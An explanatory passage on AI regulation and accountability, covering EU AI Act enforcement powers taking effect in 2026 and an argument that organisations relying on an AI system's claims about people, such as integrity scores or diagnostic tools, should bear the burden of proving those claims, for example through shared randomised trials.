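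The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two months earlier, the European Parliament had approved changes to simplify the law while keeping its main provisions (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*). The changes delay some requirements and reduce the obligations of smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

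### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Mukundan and colleagues argue that an organisation that relies on an AI system's claim about people should have to justify that claim. An employer that treats a score as evidence of poor integrity would have to show that the score measures integrity. The rejected applicant should not have to prove otherwise, because they have neither the data nor access to the system. Mukundan and colleagues also argue that a claimed benefit should count in a system's favour only as far as the evidence supports it.

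If the evidence falls short, they suggest responses such as limiting the system to a narrower use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim and reconsidering decisions already made. A hospital with good evidence that a tool detects disease, but none that it improves treatment, could use it for second opinions while a trial runs.

An organisation that relies on an AI tool may be unable to produce the evidence alone. A single hospital has too few clinicians to detect a modest effect on patients, and a developer may not have access to patients' health records. A national health service or large insurer could solve both problems by paying for the tool only if it is part of a shared trial, and by randomising its introduction across hundreds of clinics.
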